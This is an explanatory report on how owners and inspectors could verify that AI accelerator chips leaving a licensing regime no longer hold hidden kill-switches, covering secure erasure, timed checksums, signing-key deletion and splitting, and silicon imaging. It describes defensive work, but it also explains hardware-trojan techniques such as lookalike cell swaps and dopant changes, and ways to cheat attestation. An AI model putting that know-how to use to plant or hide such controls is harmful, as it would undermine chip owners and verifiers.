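These tests show how the chip responds to the inputs that the testers chose. A hidden control could do nothing until it receives one particular number, and then stop the chip. If the number is 64 bits long, there are 2⁶⁴, or about 18 billion billion, possibilities. Trying a billion of them every second would take

2⁶⁴ ÷ 10⁹ ≈ 1.84 × 10¹⁰ seconds ≈ 585 years

If every chip had the same trigger, B could divide the search among all 100,000 chips and finish in about two days. A would therefore choose a longer number. With 128 bits, the search would take the whole fleet about 10¹⁷ years.

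Even these figures understate the difficulty, because they assume the testers know where to enter the number. It could arrive in a network packet, in a file or as a sequence of ordinary calculations, and it might work only after a certain date. A could also design the control to accept any command with a valid signature. There would then be no fixed number to find, and even an engineer who had mapped the whole circuit could not produce the command without A's key.

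Passing the behavioural tests is good evidence that a chip's ordinary timer and old rules are gone, but it does almost nothing to rule out a hidden command.

### Leaving no room for the old code

A hidden command has to be recognised by either code or circuits. If it is code, the owner can try to fill the chip's memory so completely that the code has nowhere to stay. Perito and Tsudik (2010), in *Secure Code Update for Embedded Devices via Proofs of Secure Erasure*, devised a way to do this for small devices such as wireless sensors. A more powerful computer, the verifier, gives the instructions. If the device has n bits of writable memory, the procedure is:

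1. The verifier generates n random bits, keeps a copy and sends them to the device.
2. The device writes them over everything in its writable memory. The last k bits, at least 128 of them, will serve as a key, K. Call the rest R.
3. The device computes MAC(K, R) and sends back the result. A MAC, or message authentication code, is a short value that depends on both the key and every bit of the data.
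4. The verifier computes the same value from its own copy. If the two match, it loads the new firmware.

If the device keeps some old code, it lacks the space to store all of R, and it can't compress R because random data does not compress. It also can't process the bits as they arrive and discard them, because it needs K to start and K comes last. An ordinary hash would not work, because the device could compute it as the data arrived without storing the data.

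Filling a control processor's 1 MB of writable memory with random data takes about a second over a cable that carries 1 MB a second. A device that stores all the data can compute the correct 256-bit MAC and pass the test. If a 20 KB licence routine survives, the device is missing 163,840 of the random bits, and its chance of guessing the MAC is 1 in 2²⁵⁶.

Computing the MAC takes some working memory, where a very small routine might hide. Perito and Tsudik suggest including this memory in the MAC, since the verifier can work out what it should contain. On a real sensor with 644 KB of memory, sending the random data by radio took about 59 seconds, and the fastest MAC took another 28.

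The paper also describes a shortcut in which the device computes the MAC over a random selection of blocks. If a fraction f of the blocks contain old code and the verifier checks t of them, the chance of finding some is 1 − (1 − f)ᵗ. In the paper's example, the memory has 5,120 blocks of 128 bytes and the verifier checks 512. If 1 per cent of the blocks contain old code, the formula gives 99.4 per cent (the paper prints 99.94, apparently a slip). But if the old code fits in a single block, the chance is only about 10 per cent. A licence check could be small, so an owner should accept the full test.

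### When the manufacturer is the suspect

Perito and Tsudik had malware in mind, and they assume that it cannot alter the hardware. They remark that one could easily prove software attestation impossible against hardware modifications. A, however, designed the hardware, which puts each of their main assumptions in doubt:

- **The verifier knows the memory size.** The owner gets this figure from A's data sheet. If the processor has an undeclared 64 KB, it can keep 64 KB of old code there and still pass. Only an examination of the silicon could rule this out.
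- **The device has no outside help.** The owner can unplug the network, but the control processor sits next to an accelerator with tens of gigabytes of memory. It could store the random data there, keep its old code and fetch the data when it needs them. The owner has to disconnect that memory or fill it at the same time.
- **Only writable memory matters.** The small program that runs the test is in read-only memory, which nobody can overwrite, and A wrote it. A licence check in that memory, or in fixed circuits, would survive.

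A pass also doesn't mean the old contents are unrecoverable. Gil-Pons, Mauw and Trujillo-Rasua (2025), in *Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols*, distinguish this kind of erasure from data destruction, which must withstand advanced forensic techniques. If the memory held a secret key, the owner may want to destroy the component as well.

Later researchers have mostly tried to relax the assumption that the device gets no outside help. *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements* (Bursuc, Mauw and colleagues, 2024) describes a protocol designed to work even if the device can communicate with a distant accomplice. Once the memory is full, the verifier asks for randomly chosen blocks, one at a time, and rejects any answer that takes too long. A distant accomplice cannot reply in time. This is useful for a sensor on a wireless network, but a chip owner can get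 the same protection by unplugging a cable. The time limit probably wouldn't expose an accomplice on the same circuit board, because a signal crosses a few centimetres in less than a nanosecond.

Gil-Pons and colleagues compared seven erasure methods on three microcontrollers and found that none was best overall. On the fastest device, the methods took between 1.3 and 29.7 seconds to erase 8 KB. The quickest guaranteed erasure of only one thirty-second of the memory. Perito and Tsudik's method took 23.2 seconds, mainly because it sends so much data over Bluetooth, and it still lacks a formal proof of security. Bursuc and colleagues' methods have such a proof. When they use 71 timed questions, a device that has erased less than 90 per cent of its memory has a 1 in 1,000 chance of passing. If the same share applied to the 1 MB control processor, about 100 KB could remain unerased, which is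 ample room for a licence check.

These experiments erased less than 2 per cent of each microcontroller's memory, because a larger test risked overwriting memory that the program was using. They measure speed and don't show that a device can be wiped completely. Nobody appears to have published a proof of secure erasure on the control processor of an AI chip.

### Timing the chip's own checksum

Timing-based attestation tries to show that the code already on a device is the right code. In SWATT, an early scheme that Perito and Tsudik describe, the verifier sends a random seed, and the device computes a checksum of its memory, reading it in an order that depends on the seed. Malware could keep a clean copy of the original code and redirect the reads to it, but each redirection takes time, so the verifier accepts the answer only if it is both correct and prompt. The device needs no key, so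 the method could still work after retirement.

Castelluccia, Francillon and colleagues (2009) demonstrated working attacks that cheat such schemes on ordinary sensors. One attack builds malicious behaviour from fragments of the legitimate program, so it has little code of its own to hide. Another compresses the legitimate code to make room for malware and unpacks that code whenever the checksum needs it. They also attacked SWATT directly and argued that it would be difficult to fix. Perito, who worked on these attacks, then developed secure erasure with Tsudik as an alternative that does not depend on tight timing.

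Researchers have mostly responded with better designs. Bursuc and colleagues describe a later scheme, similar to SWATT, that comes with a formal proof. They object that it still fails if another machine can compute the answer, and that one long calculation gives an attacker time to find shortcuts. Gligor and Woo (2019), in *Establishing Software Root of Trust Unconditionally*, claim a much stronger result, which needs no secrets or trusted hardware modules and assumes no limit on the attacker's computing power. But they acknowledge that the verifier has to start from the specification of the system's chipset and device controllers. For a retired chip, that specification would come from A. Research on the timing approach continues, for example in *TrustCheckpoints* (2025), which applies it to embedded devices.

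*SAGE* (Ivanov, Rothenberger et al., 2022) applied the method to an AI chip, Nvidia's A100. The program computes a checksum over its own instructions while keeping all 108 of the chip's multiprocessors busy and using every available register, the fastest kind of storage. If added code needs another register, the chip has to move data to slower memory, where access takes about 30 clock cycles instead of 4. The program also rewrites some of its own instructions as it runs, which makes it harder to substitute an altered copy.

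SAGE uses no secrets embedded in the GPU, but it depends on the GPU's hardware and driver being trustworthy. The verifier must also know the GPU's exact model, number of cores and clock speed. If A had built a chip that could secretly run faster than its specification, the chip could do extra work and still answer on time. A licence check on a separate control processor might not slow the checksum at all. The verifier runs in a protected area of an Intel processor, so the owner would also have to trust Intel.

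Ivanov and colleagues also had to work out Nvidia's instruction format, because the company publishes very little about it. They found it very difficult to control the timing as they needed to without Nvidia's support. A retirement agreement could require A to supply this documentation. Even then, SAGE would be better at finding altered software than at finding something the manufacturer built in.

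### Watching the connections

A dormant command is harmless until it reaches the chip, so the owner can also guard the routes it might take. Baker and colleagues propose network taps, which copy the data passing between AI chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. They intend these tools for checking on chip owners, but an owner could use similar equipment to check on A.

The owner would place a gateway between the chips and the outside world, allow only the connections its work requires, and log any other attempts. This is a strong test of whether a chip still reports its location or use to A, because those reports have to leave the building. The gateway can also stop an unexpected firmware update, but it cannot reliably stop a trigger inside data that the chip is supposed to receive. A 128-bit trigger is only 16 bytes long, and the owner has no way to recognise it in a terabyte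 of training text. Shuffling the text or re-encoding images might break up some triggers, but A could design one that survives this.

Power sensors are less useful here because a circuit waiting for a number uses almost no power, while the chip around it draws hundreds of watts. Baker and colleagues expect that evaders will be able to get around both taps and sensors until there is substantial further research.

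An independent security processor would give the owner more control. Servers already contain a management controller, which Petrie and Aarne suggest replacing with a guarantee processor. After retirement, the owner could install a processor in its place from a supplier that A does not influence. If the accelerator's firmware is in a separate memory chip, this processor could read every byte before the accelerator powers on, compare the hash with the one the owner approved, and keep the accelerator off if they differ. This would restore much of secure boot's protection without relying on A's keys or on what the accelerator reports about itself. However, the processor can't inspect code or circuits inside the accelerator, and State C would have to trust equipment that B controls unless B and C had both vetted it.

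The table shows which of the five claims each test supports.

| Test | Coverage | Function | Authority | No second path | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last signed report | No | Yes, if A is honest | No | No | No |
| Physical fingerprint | Partly: could expose a chip counted twice | No | No | No | No |
| Running past the licence date | No | Yes, for the known timer | No | No | No |
| Running a blocked job | No | Yes, for the rules tested | No | No | No |
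| Installing the owner's firmware and refusing A's | No | Partly | Partly: A may have another key | No | Partly: blocks ordinary updates |
| Proof of secure erasure | No | Yes, for code in writable memory | Partly: removes keys stored there | Partly: software only | No |
| Timed checksum | No | Partly: checks the code it covers | No | No | No |
| Owner's network gateway | No | Yes, for reports sent to A | Partly: blocks commands it can recognise | Partly | Yes, for remote updates |
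| Owner's security processor | No | Partly: checks external firmware | Partly: blocks unapproved firmware | No | Yes, for external firmware |

Inspectors should copy the old firmware before anyone erases it, because they may want to study it later. They can then collect the last signed report and the fingerprints, erase the old firmware and load the published firmware. The 90-day test should come after all of this. If the owner replaced the firmware after the test, the result would apply to code no longer on the chip.

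## Ending the power to sign licences and updates

Even if all 100,000 chips in B run published firmware with no licence check, A can restore the check with a signed update as long as it holds a key that the chips accept. A thief with a copy of the key could do the same.

A signing key stays dangerous after its holder stops using it if other systems still accept its signatures. The Domain Name System (DNS), which turns internet names into network addresses, has a master signing key. The servers that look names up store the public half of this key as a "trust anchor". ICANN, the non-profit that coordinates internet names, replaced the key on 11 October 2026. *Trust Anchors and Rollovers*, a page from IANA, the ICANN function that manages the key, shows that the old key has stopped signing but remains a valid trust anchor until it is revoked, which is due in January 2027. Until then, those servers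 will still accept a signature made with the old key.

### Why nobody can prove a deletion

A typical signing key is 32 bytes long, short enough to write on a slip of paper, and copying it leaves the original unchanged. If outsiders examine A's equipment and find zeros where the key used to be, they learn that this copy is gone. They would find the same zeros if an employee had copied the key three years earlier, so the likelihood ratio is close to one, as it was for attestation. A proof of secure erasure doesn't help either, because it covers only one device's memory and the copy could be somewhere else.

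Quantum physics allows an exception, called certified deletion. The sender encrypts a message partly into quantum states, which nobody can copy perfectly. To delete it, the recipient measures those states in a way that destroys the information needed for decryption, and sends the results back as a certificate. A recipient who produces a valid certificate provably can no longer read the message, except with negligible probability, even if they later get the decryption key. But this protects a sender against a recipient who has never read the message. A already has its signing key as ordinary bits, and encrypting one copy in quantum states would not delete the others.

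A therefore can't prove that it has no copy, but it can make a secret copy less likely to exist or less useful to whoever has it.

### Deleting a key in front of witnesses

Organisations usually keep valuable keys in a hardware security module (HSM), a small computer that generates keys and signs with them internally. Destroying the module destroys the key if the key has never left it.

ICANN deleted an earlier DNS master key, made in 2010, from such modules. IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 37* (2019) records the event, which took place in Culpeper, Virginia, on 16 May 2019. ICANN broadcast it live and published the script, along with the signing computer's operating system and its hash. The rules in IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Procedure* (2022), a later version, require these steps:

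1. Activate the module.
2. Delete the key.
3. Verify that the key is no longer in the module.
4. Make new backups containing only the current keys, if necessary.
5. Destroy any backups that contain the expired key.
6. Deactivate the module.

At least nine people have to take part. Three are "crypto officers" from the wider internet community. They do not work for ICANN, and they hold the keys to the boxes containing the module's access cards. A could copy most of this procedure, with B and C supplying the officers.

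The main weakness is that ICANN deliberately copies its keys in case a module fails. Its procedure calls for two backups of every new key at each of its two sites. In 2019, the second site was due to delete its copy three months after the first (Prangnell, 2019, *Retention of the 2010 KSK*). The backups are encrypted with a key split among seven outsiders, any five of whom can reconstruct it. If somebody had kept an old backup, five of them could use it to recover the deleted key. An inspector of A's ceremony would have to trace every backup made since A created its key.

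Destroying the hardware can also go wrong. In February 2018 ICANN disposed of an old module that it had already erased. It ruled out shredding because that could release toxic dust in a small, crowded room, and hired a company to punch through the module with a press. APNIC's *Destroying the Root DNSSEC Hardware Security Module* (2018) reports that the press broke the module but left the cores of some chips mostly intact, so punching did not guarantee that the data was gone. A should test its method on a spare module first.

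Outsiders also have to trust that the module never released the key. A hardware security expert told Baker and colleagues that the security community had been able to break the guarantees of every HSM it had got hold of. A would have had unsupervised access to its modules for years. IANA asks only for "reasonable certainty" that a decommissioned module's keys are gone.

Deleting the signing key, even honestly, does not invalidate anything A has already signed. A could first sign a release that restores the licence check, with a version number high enough that rollback protection would not block it. That release would still work after A had destroyed every copy of the key in front of witnesses.

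ICANN's ceremony was good enough because few people suspected ICANN of wanting to keep the key, and because ICANN had revoked the key four months earlier. Outsiders do suspect A of wanting to keep its key, so A's ceremony would persuade them much less.

### Splitting the key among rivals

The parties can reduce their dependence on any one holder by splitting the key. In a 3-of-5 scheme, five holders each have a share, and any three can sign. One way to do this is to hide the key s in a quadratic curve

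f(x) = s + ax + bx²

where a and b are random numbers and all arithmetic is modulo a large prime. The holders get the values f(1) to f(5). Three points determine the curve, and with it s = f(0). With only two points, every possible value of s still fits exactly one curve, so two shares reveal nothing about the key.

At least n − k + 1 holders must destroy their shares to end the signing power of a k-of-n quorum, by the rule given earlier. In a 3-of-5 scheme, three holders must do so, and it doesn't matter if the other two keep theirs forever.

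Suppose each of the five holders has an independent 10 per cent chance of secretly keeping a copy of its share. The chance that at least three do so is about 0.9 per cent, compared with 10 per cent if a single holder had the whole key. Independence is hard to achieve, though. Encryption Consulting, a vendor that calls 3-of-5 a common choice for companies' master keys, advises setting the quorum high enough that collusion would need people from different teams. Similarly, three agencies of A's government would count as one holder. If the holders are A, B, C and two neutral states, B knows that its own share is gone but has to trust that two others are gone too. It may reasonably worry that A and C, which both have reasons to restrain B, will persuade one of the neutral states to join them.

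A higher quorum makes retirement easier to trust. If all five holders had to sign, B could end the signing power by destroying its own share, without having to trust anyone. But any group of holders large enough to end the power by destroying their shares could also block a licence by refusing to sign while the mechanism is in service. With a quorum of five, C alone could stop B's chips within 90 days this way.

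The key also has to be split from the start. If A generates the whole key and then hands out shares, it could keep a copy. The holders can avoid this by each generating a part of the key and using a protocol that signs without ever bringing the parts together. In the example, A has had the whole key for years, so splitting it now would not prove that A can no longer sign alone.

### The Zcash ceremonies

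Zcash, a cryptocurrency with private transactions, never had a whole key. Before its launch in 2016, its developers had to generate public parameters. Anyone who obtained the corresponding secret, which they called "toxic waste", could have counterfeited coins. Electric Coin Company's *The Design of the Ceremony* describes how six people in different places each generated one part of the secret. They used newly bought computers with the radios removed, and carried messages to and from them on write-once DVDs. Each person then deleted their part. Rebuilding the secret required all six parts, so one honest deletion was enough to prevent this. In the formula, k and n are both 6, so n − k + 1 is 1.

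Zcash could require all six parts of its secret because nobody needed the secret again. A licensing key has to keep signing for years, so if signing required every part, losing one would stop every chip.

One participant, the Bitcoin developer Peter Todd, was sceptical of the ceremony beforehand, which makes collusion less plausible. But the organiser had chosen the other five as people he personally trusted, and the organiser also admitted that strangers could not have proof. All six might have staged the whole event, including the video, as a "stage-magic trick". A second ceremony in 2018 had about 90 participants, according to Coin Bureau. A stranger is more likely to trust at least one person in a group that large. In a ceremony for a chip key, B and C could each take part themselves.

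In March 2018 a company cryptographer found that the published transcript of the first ceremony contained extra values that would let anyone forge coins without the secret, so deleting the secret could not have fixed the flaw. The company took the transcript down and said that somebody had deleted it by accident, which it later disclosed was a cover story (Electric Coin Company, 2019). One employee had a backup, which the company later destroyed. After fixing the flaw, the company rebuilt the transcript from the participants' DVDs. It found no evidence that anyone had forged coins, and it had a good reason for the secrecy. Still, people who heard that the file was lost could not have known about the backup, and the data survived on the DVDs even after the backup was destroyed.

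### Making the chips refuse the key

If the chips no longer accept A's signature, surviving copies of A's signing key matter much less. The final update can replace A's public key with the owner's, and many chips could also record the revocation in one-time fuses. But if the start-up program in the silicon has A's public key fixed in it with no way to revoke it, later firmware cannot override it, and the owner would need a separate security processor to screen updates.

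The DNS case shows why a key's holder should revoke it before deleting it. In January 2019, the 2010 key had to sign its own revocation to prove that the request came from someone who held the key (Larson, 2019, *Root zone KSK-2010 is now revoked*). If ICANN had deleted the key first, it could not have revoked it this way.

A also needs its key for the test. The outsiders should pick a random number and have A sign a harmless new release that contains it, with a higher version number than any before. An unconverted chip should install this release and a converted one should refuse it. An old release that A signed would be a weaker test, because rollback protection might reject it for its version number alone. The outsiders should repeat the test with a licence and a rule, since A may use different keys for them. If the test takes each chip out of service for ten minutes, testing the whole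 fleet would cost about $15,000 in idle time at the earlier rate of $21 a day, so sampling is unnecessary.

Chips that miss the update will still accept A's signatures. The DNS has the same problem with servers that have been switched off for a long time. Before ICANN deleted the 2010 key, some people asked it to keep a copy in case a future technique could use it to update such servers. Prangnell explains that IANA refused, partly because nobody had given a strong indication of how they would use the key. A doesn't need to keep its own key for forgotten chips, though it will be tempted to. It can sign the final release in advance for each serial number on the list, and those files will work after the key is gone. This would not cover the 300 missing chips, because they would not be on the list.

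The parties could also leave the licence check in place and let the owner approve the licences. Baker and colleagues suggest a version of this for an agreement still in force. In their version, a few of the owner's chips would approve licence requests, and the other side would monitor all communication with them, so it could see every licence but veto none. At retirement, A could transfer approval to B in the same way. This would suit State C, which would get a dated record of the licences. But whoever controls the approving chips can still stop the fleet, so a firm in B might only exchange A's control for its own government's. Sabotaging those chips would also cut off the licences, and Baker and colleagues recommend keeping backups in highly secure places.

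A refusal test covers only the keys that the testers know about. A chip could contain a second public key whose secret half has never been mentioned by A, and still refuse the declared key every time. Finding the second key requires examining the silicon.

### Publishing the key

Publishing the secret key is easy to prove, unlike deleting it. If A posts it, anyone can sign a message with it and check the signature against the public key in the chips. A can then no longer coerce B by withholding licences, because B can sign its own.

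The drawback of publishing the key is that everyone else can sign too. If the key approves firmware, a criminal could use it to sign a release that ruins the chips, and A could do the same and blame a criminal. A key that only grants extra hours is much safer to publish, because the worst a stranger can do with it is let a chip run. State C would object even to publishing that key, since whoever has the missing chips could then license them indefinitely.

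Publishing the key does no harm to chips that already refuse it, and it lets every owner repeat the refusal test with the real key at any time. But it would expose any chip that missed the update to attack, so destroying the key is safer unless the parties are confident that they have found nearly all such chips.

### The safest order for the 100,000 chips

For the example, the steps should go in this order:

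1. A declares every public key that the chips accept for firmware, licences or rules.
2. The owners install a final release that removes the licence check and replaces A's keys with their own.
3. The outsiders have A sign fresh test files, and offer them to every chip on the list.
4. The owners update and retest any chip that accepts a file.
5. The owners blow the revocation fuses, if the chips have them. This comes after the tests because nobody can undo it.
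6. A destroys its modules, backups and key shares at all its sites on the same day, in front of B and C.

If the ceremony came first, nobody could renew the licences of chips that still had a timer, and A could no longer sign the test files.

The refusal test in step 3 is much stronger evidence than the ceremony in step 6. A would hold much the same ceremony whether or not it had a copy of the key, but a chip that still accepts A's key should install the test file. Even if one such chip in a hundred refused the file because of a fault, a refusal would be about 100 times more likely from a converted chip than from an unconverted one. An outsider who started at even odds that the chip was converted would end at about 100 to 1. The test also covers files that A signed in the past with the declared keys, and B can run it on its own chips in its own buildings. The ceremony is still worth holding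 because the only protection for chips that missed the update is that nobody can sign for them any more.

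## Examining the silicon

A second public key, or a circuit that responds to a secret command, has to exist in the chip as transistors and wires. An outsider with a good enough microscope could look for it without relying on the chip's own output. If A says a circuit is absent, inspectors can look at the place where it would have been. If A says it has disconnected the circuit, they can check that the connecting wire is gone, and they could check a blown fuse in a similar way. But if A says a value in memory keeps the circuit inactive, an image of the wiring is little help because it doesn't show what the memory holds.

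Checking a declared circuit may mean examining a few thousandths of a square millimetre at a spot A pointed out. Ruling out a second path is far harder because inspectors have to search the whole chip.

### Comparing a chip with its design

Manufacturers build chips in layers, with transistors in the silicon at the bottom and a stack of metal layers above that connects them. Engineers mostly assemble the design from standard cells, small ready-made blocks that each perform one logical operation, and fill the gaps with empty filler cells. They send the factory a layout file that gives the position of every shape on every layer. An inspector who has this file can photograph a chip and check the images against the layout for differences.

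Puschner, Moos and colleagues, in *Red Team vs. Blue Team*, tested how well this works on four chips from successive generations, labelled 90, 65, 40 and 28 nanometres. A smaller number means a newer and denser process. The researchers could not add circuits to finished chips, so Moos, who had designed them, altered the layout files instead, as Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* explains. He made ten changes per chip at random positions, 40 among 3.4 million cells. The others had to find them without knowing what or where they were:

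1. They milled and etched away the silicon from the back of the chip until they reached the underside of the cells.
2. They took several thousand pictures with a scanning electron microscope and stitched them together.
3. Software lined up the result with the layout file and cut out a picture of each cell.
4. Where the file showed an empty filler cell, the software looked for vias, the small vertical connections that only working cells have. It compared every other cell with a reference picture of the same type.

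| Generation | Area imaged | Imaging time | Changes found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 2.09 mm² | 34 hours | 10 of 10 | 136 |
| 65 nm | 1.85 mm² | 23 hours | 10 of 10 | 6 |
| 40 nm | 1.05 mm² | 53 hours | 10 of 10 | 15 |
| 28 nm | 0.96 mm² | 36 hours | 7 of 10 | 360 |

The researchers found 37 of the 40 changes, including every added cell. The three they missed were among the six cells on the 28 nm chip that Moos had replaced with a different type. Dust and debris affected 161 cells. On a chip that dense, a single hair can hide a whole row of cells. The researchers expect a clean room, a microscope designed for chips and better software to improve the results.

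Current AI chips are several generations beyond 28 nm. Nvidia's H100, which is no longer new, uses a 5 nm-class process and has about 80 billion transistors on 814 mm² of silicon. At the speed of the 28 nm test, one microscope would take about three and a half years to image that area. If the finer features needed pixels half as wide, it would take 14 years, or about 100 days with 50 microscopes. At the test's rate of false alarms per square millimetre, the software would also raise about 300,000 of them. Better equipment should reduce all these figures, but nobody appears to have published such a comparison for a current AI chip.

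### Changes that a picture can miss

Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, reanalyzed the same images to find out whether poor image quality or the cells themselves had caused the misses. They averaged the via positions from 50 examples of each cell type, which removed most of the noise, and then compared the averages. Their method found all the changes the earlier one missed, though it raised more false alarms on the 65 nm chip.

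However, some cells with different functions have identical via patterns. The 28 nm chip had five such pairs, the 90 and 40 nm chips had one each, and the 65 nm chip had none. Most of the pairs are opposites, such as a buffer, which passes a signal on unchanged, and an inverter, which flips it. Moos had chosen his replacements at random, but a knowledgeable attacker would swap cells that look alike. Dorschel and colleagues showed in a simulated design that two or three such swaps could disable a processor's access controls.

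They conclude that sharper images alone won't solve the problem, and they expect it to get worse in newer generations. But designers can avoid it with little increase in chip area or power use. Excluding the nine lookalike cell types from a 28 nm design increased its area by 0.013 per cent and its power use by 0.022 per cent. A could do this in its next product, but it is too late for the 100,000 chips already in B.

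An attacker can also alter a circuit without changing its layout. Manufacturers dope silicon with traces of other elements to control how each transistor conducts. *Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans* (Becker et al., 2013) proposed changing only this doping, without moving a wire or via. Most forms of inspection, including electron microscopes and X-rays, would miss such a change, according to *Infra-Red, In-Situ (IRIS) Inspection of Silicon* (Huang, 2023).

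That is probably too pessimistic. Sugawara and colleagues replied to Becker's group in 2014 with *Reversing Stealthy Dopant-Level Circuits*, and Dorschel and colleagues agree that some electron microscope techniques can show differences in doping. Holler, Odstrcil and colleagues (2020), in *Chip Scan*, add that X-ray fluorescence can detect the doping elements. Doing this across a whole chip is difficult. *Two Countermeasures Against Hardware Trojans Exploiting Non-Zero Aliasing Probability of BIST* (2015) puts the cost of imaging the contact layer, just above the transistors, at 16 times that of a metal layer, and calls the search extremely difficult in practice for large modern designs. Inspectors could still check the doping in a small area they already suspected.

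### Looking inside without destroying the chip

Electron microscopy destroys the chip, so owners will accept it only for a small sample. Infrared imaging is gentler because silicon becomes transparent at wavelengths of around 1,000 to 1,100 nanometres. Huang removed the infrared filter from an ordinary digital camera, lit the backs of chips with infrared lamps and photographed the circuits through the silicon. This works on a chip still attached to its circuit board, provided the back is exposed. On a data-centre chip, a technician would have to remove the cooler first.

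The picture shows details down to about a micrometre (a thousandth of a millimetre). A single logic gate is smaller than that even at 28 nm, so inspectors can count the memory blocks and see their sizes but cannot read the logic. Halfacree reports in *Andrew "bunnie" Huang's IRIS Robot Peers Behind Silicon Chips* that a robot Huang built now scans a chip in minutes.

X-rays can show much finer detail. In ptychography, researchers shine a laser-like X-ray beam through many overlapping spots on a chip and record how it scatters. A computer then works out the three-dimensional structure that best fits the scattering patterns. The beam has to come from a synchrotron, a particle accelerator the size of a large building.

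The sharpest image so far, at 4 nanometres, came from the Swiss Light Source in 2024. Collecting the data took 40 hours, according to Physics Today's *Imaging advance enables 3D maps of the smallest microchips* (2024). But the sample was less than five micrometres across, and the researchers had to cut it out of a chip, according to the Paul Scherrer Institute's *New X-ray world record*. For intact chips, the same laboratory had already developed laminography, which tilts the chip so that the beam passes through its thin dimension. Holler and colleagues tested it by putting a false wiring pattern in a design file, and their software found the mismatch automatically.

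| Method | Finest detail | Area and time | Equipment | Effect on the chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electron microscope | Single cells at 28 nm | 0.96 mm² in 36 hours | Specialist laboratory | Destroys it |
| Infrared camera | About 1,000 nm | A small chip in minutes | Modified consumer camera | None |
| X-ray laminography, overview | 500 nm | 0.09 mm² in 30 hours | Synchrotron | Leaves the silicon intact |
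| X-ray laminography, close-up | 19 nm | A circle 0.04 mm across in 60 hours | Synchrotron | Leaves the silicon intact |
| X-ray tomography | 4 nm | A sample under 0.005 mm across in 40 hours | Synchrotron | Requires cutting out a sample |

The close-up scan would suit a declared cut, because the inspectors would know where to point the beam. But scanning an area the size of an H100 at that speed would take about 4,400 years. The instrument also only accepts chips up to 1.2 centimetres square, and an H100 is more than twice as wide.

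Levi and Aeppli, who helped develop the method, are much more optimistic in *The Naked Chip* (2022). They expect brighter beams and better optics to deliver 10,000 times as many X-rays one day. If scanning times fell in proportion, the 4,400 years would become about five months. They also predict a scan of a whole square centimetre at 250 nanometres in under 30 hours. A more recent paper from the same team, *High-resolution, Data-driven 3D X-ray Imaging of Microchips using Ptychography* (Aidukas, Phillips and colleagues, 2025), says that high-resolution X-ray methods are still too slow for large-scale chip inspection, though it proposes ways to speed them up.

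Inspectors could use smaller X-ray machines instead of a synchrotron. Commercial ones typically resolve 300 nanometres to a micrometre, and *Using a 4-megapixel hybrid photon counting detector* (2026) describes a laboratory machine that can image a chip's 160-nanometre features. That resolution would be enough to check some of the coarser wiring but not the transistors. An inspector could keep such a machine under guard near the data centre. By contrast, many people handle a chip on its way to a synchrotron, and Huang points out that somebody could swap or alter it.

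### The suspect's own design

Puschner's and Dorschel's groups both assume that the designer is honest and the factory might cheat. At retirement, however, the outsiders suspect the designer, A. If A put a hidden control in its own design, the control is in both the layout file and the chip, so the two match. Comparing them would show only that the factory built what A drew, and someone would still have to work out what the design contains.

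A hidden control can be small. A circuit that detects one specific 128-bit number might take about 300 cells (a rough guess). At the density of the 28 nm test chip, it would fit in a square 14 micrometres wide, and on an AI chip it would be even smaller. In the layout file, these would be ordinary cells among perhaps a billion.

Reviewers would therefore want the hardware description, the code in which engineers write a chip's logic before software turns it into a layout, because it is much easier to follow than a billion cells. A won't hand it over. The code is A's most valuable secret, B may be trying to build its own AI chips, and A's government already restricts what B can buy. A might offer to run the comparison itself and announce the result, but B has no reason to trust A's microscope or computer.

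Without the files, B can still photograph its chips at home, and with enough work its engineers could reconstruct parts of the circuit. But Huang notes that with a closed design "we don't know what we're looking at, or what we're looking for". In *IRIS (Infra-Red, in situ) Project Updates*, Huang also complains that makers of security chips give users no way to inspect them.

### How warhead inspectors handled secrets

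Nuclear inspectors have a similar problem. If a state offers to dismantle a warhead, they want to confirm that the sealed container holds one. They could check by measuring its radiation, but that would also reveal details of the design, which the owner may not share.

Britain, which has nuclear weapons, and Norway, which does not, began working on this together in 2007 in the UK–Norway Initiative. They developed an information barrier, a box containing a radiation detector and simple electronics. The box analyses the radiation without revealing the measurements and shows only a green or red light, depending on whether it has found weapons-grade plutonium.

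The owner fears that the box will leak secrets, and the inspectors fear that the owner has rigged it to show green. The partners therefore designed it jointly, and the inspectors pick at random which copy to use and which to take away and examine. If the owner supplies ten boxes and rigs one, there is a one in ten chance that the inspectors use the rigged box and a nine in ten chance that they take it apart. The box they use must stay behind because it may still contain secret measurements.

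Glaser, Barak and Goldston (2014), in *A Zero-Knowledge Protocol for Nuclear Warhead Verification*, found a way to avoid recording the secret at all. They compare a warhead with a reference warhead that both sides accept as real. A beam of neutrons passes through the object to an array of detectors that count them. Before the test, the owner secretly loads each detector with a starting count

h = N − t

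where t is the number of neutrons that a genuine warhead would let through to that detector, and N is a total that both sides know. If the test adds m neutrons, the inspectors read h + m. For a genuine warhead, m is about equal to t, so every detector shows roughly N and the inspectors learn nothing about the design.

With N = 1,000 and t = 300, for example, the owner loads a starting count of 700. A fake that lets 400 neutrons through gives a reading of 1,100. The excess of 100 is about three times the normal random variation of √1,000, or 32. The starting counts must also vary randomly, or the noise in the readings would reveal t.

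An owner with a fake warhead might load one set of detectors so that the fake passes. To prevent this, the owner has to prepare several sets, and the inspectors choose at random which to use on the reference and which on the warhead being tested. With two sets, the owner has a one in two chance of cheating undetected. The chance of doing so in all of ten independent tests is 1 in 1,024.

The 2014 paper relied on computer simulations. Glaser and Goldston later worked with other colleagues on an experiment that compared arrangements of metal cubes.

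### What would work for chips

An information barrier suits the comparison between a chip and its layout file. Because B owns the sampled chip, A risks little by letting B photograph it with B's own microscope. Only the computer that holds A's file needs a barrier. B would supply the pictures, and the computer would report how many cells did not match and where they were.

Somebody has to look at each false alarm in both the picture and the file, which might worry A. At the rate found in the 28 nm test, however, these checks would expose only about one cell in 4,000. Inspectors could avoid most of these checks by imaging a second chip made from the same masks. Dust will usually fall somewhere else on the second chip, but a change the factory made to the masks will cause a mismatch in the same place on both.

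Choosing the equipment at random is harder than it was for warheads. A radiation detector can be simple enough to take apart and understand, but the computer for this job would contain processors as hard to inspect as many of the chips in dispute. A and B could instead each bring a computer and require the two results to match. This would detect a rigged result but not a leak, so both computers would have to stay in a shielded room and be destroyed afterwards.

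A should also publish a hash of its layout file before anyone draws the sample. B and C could then be sure that A showed them both the same file and did not edit it after learning which chips they chose.

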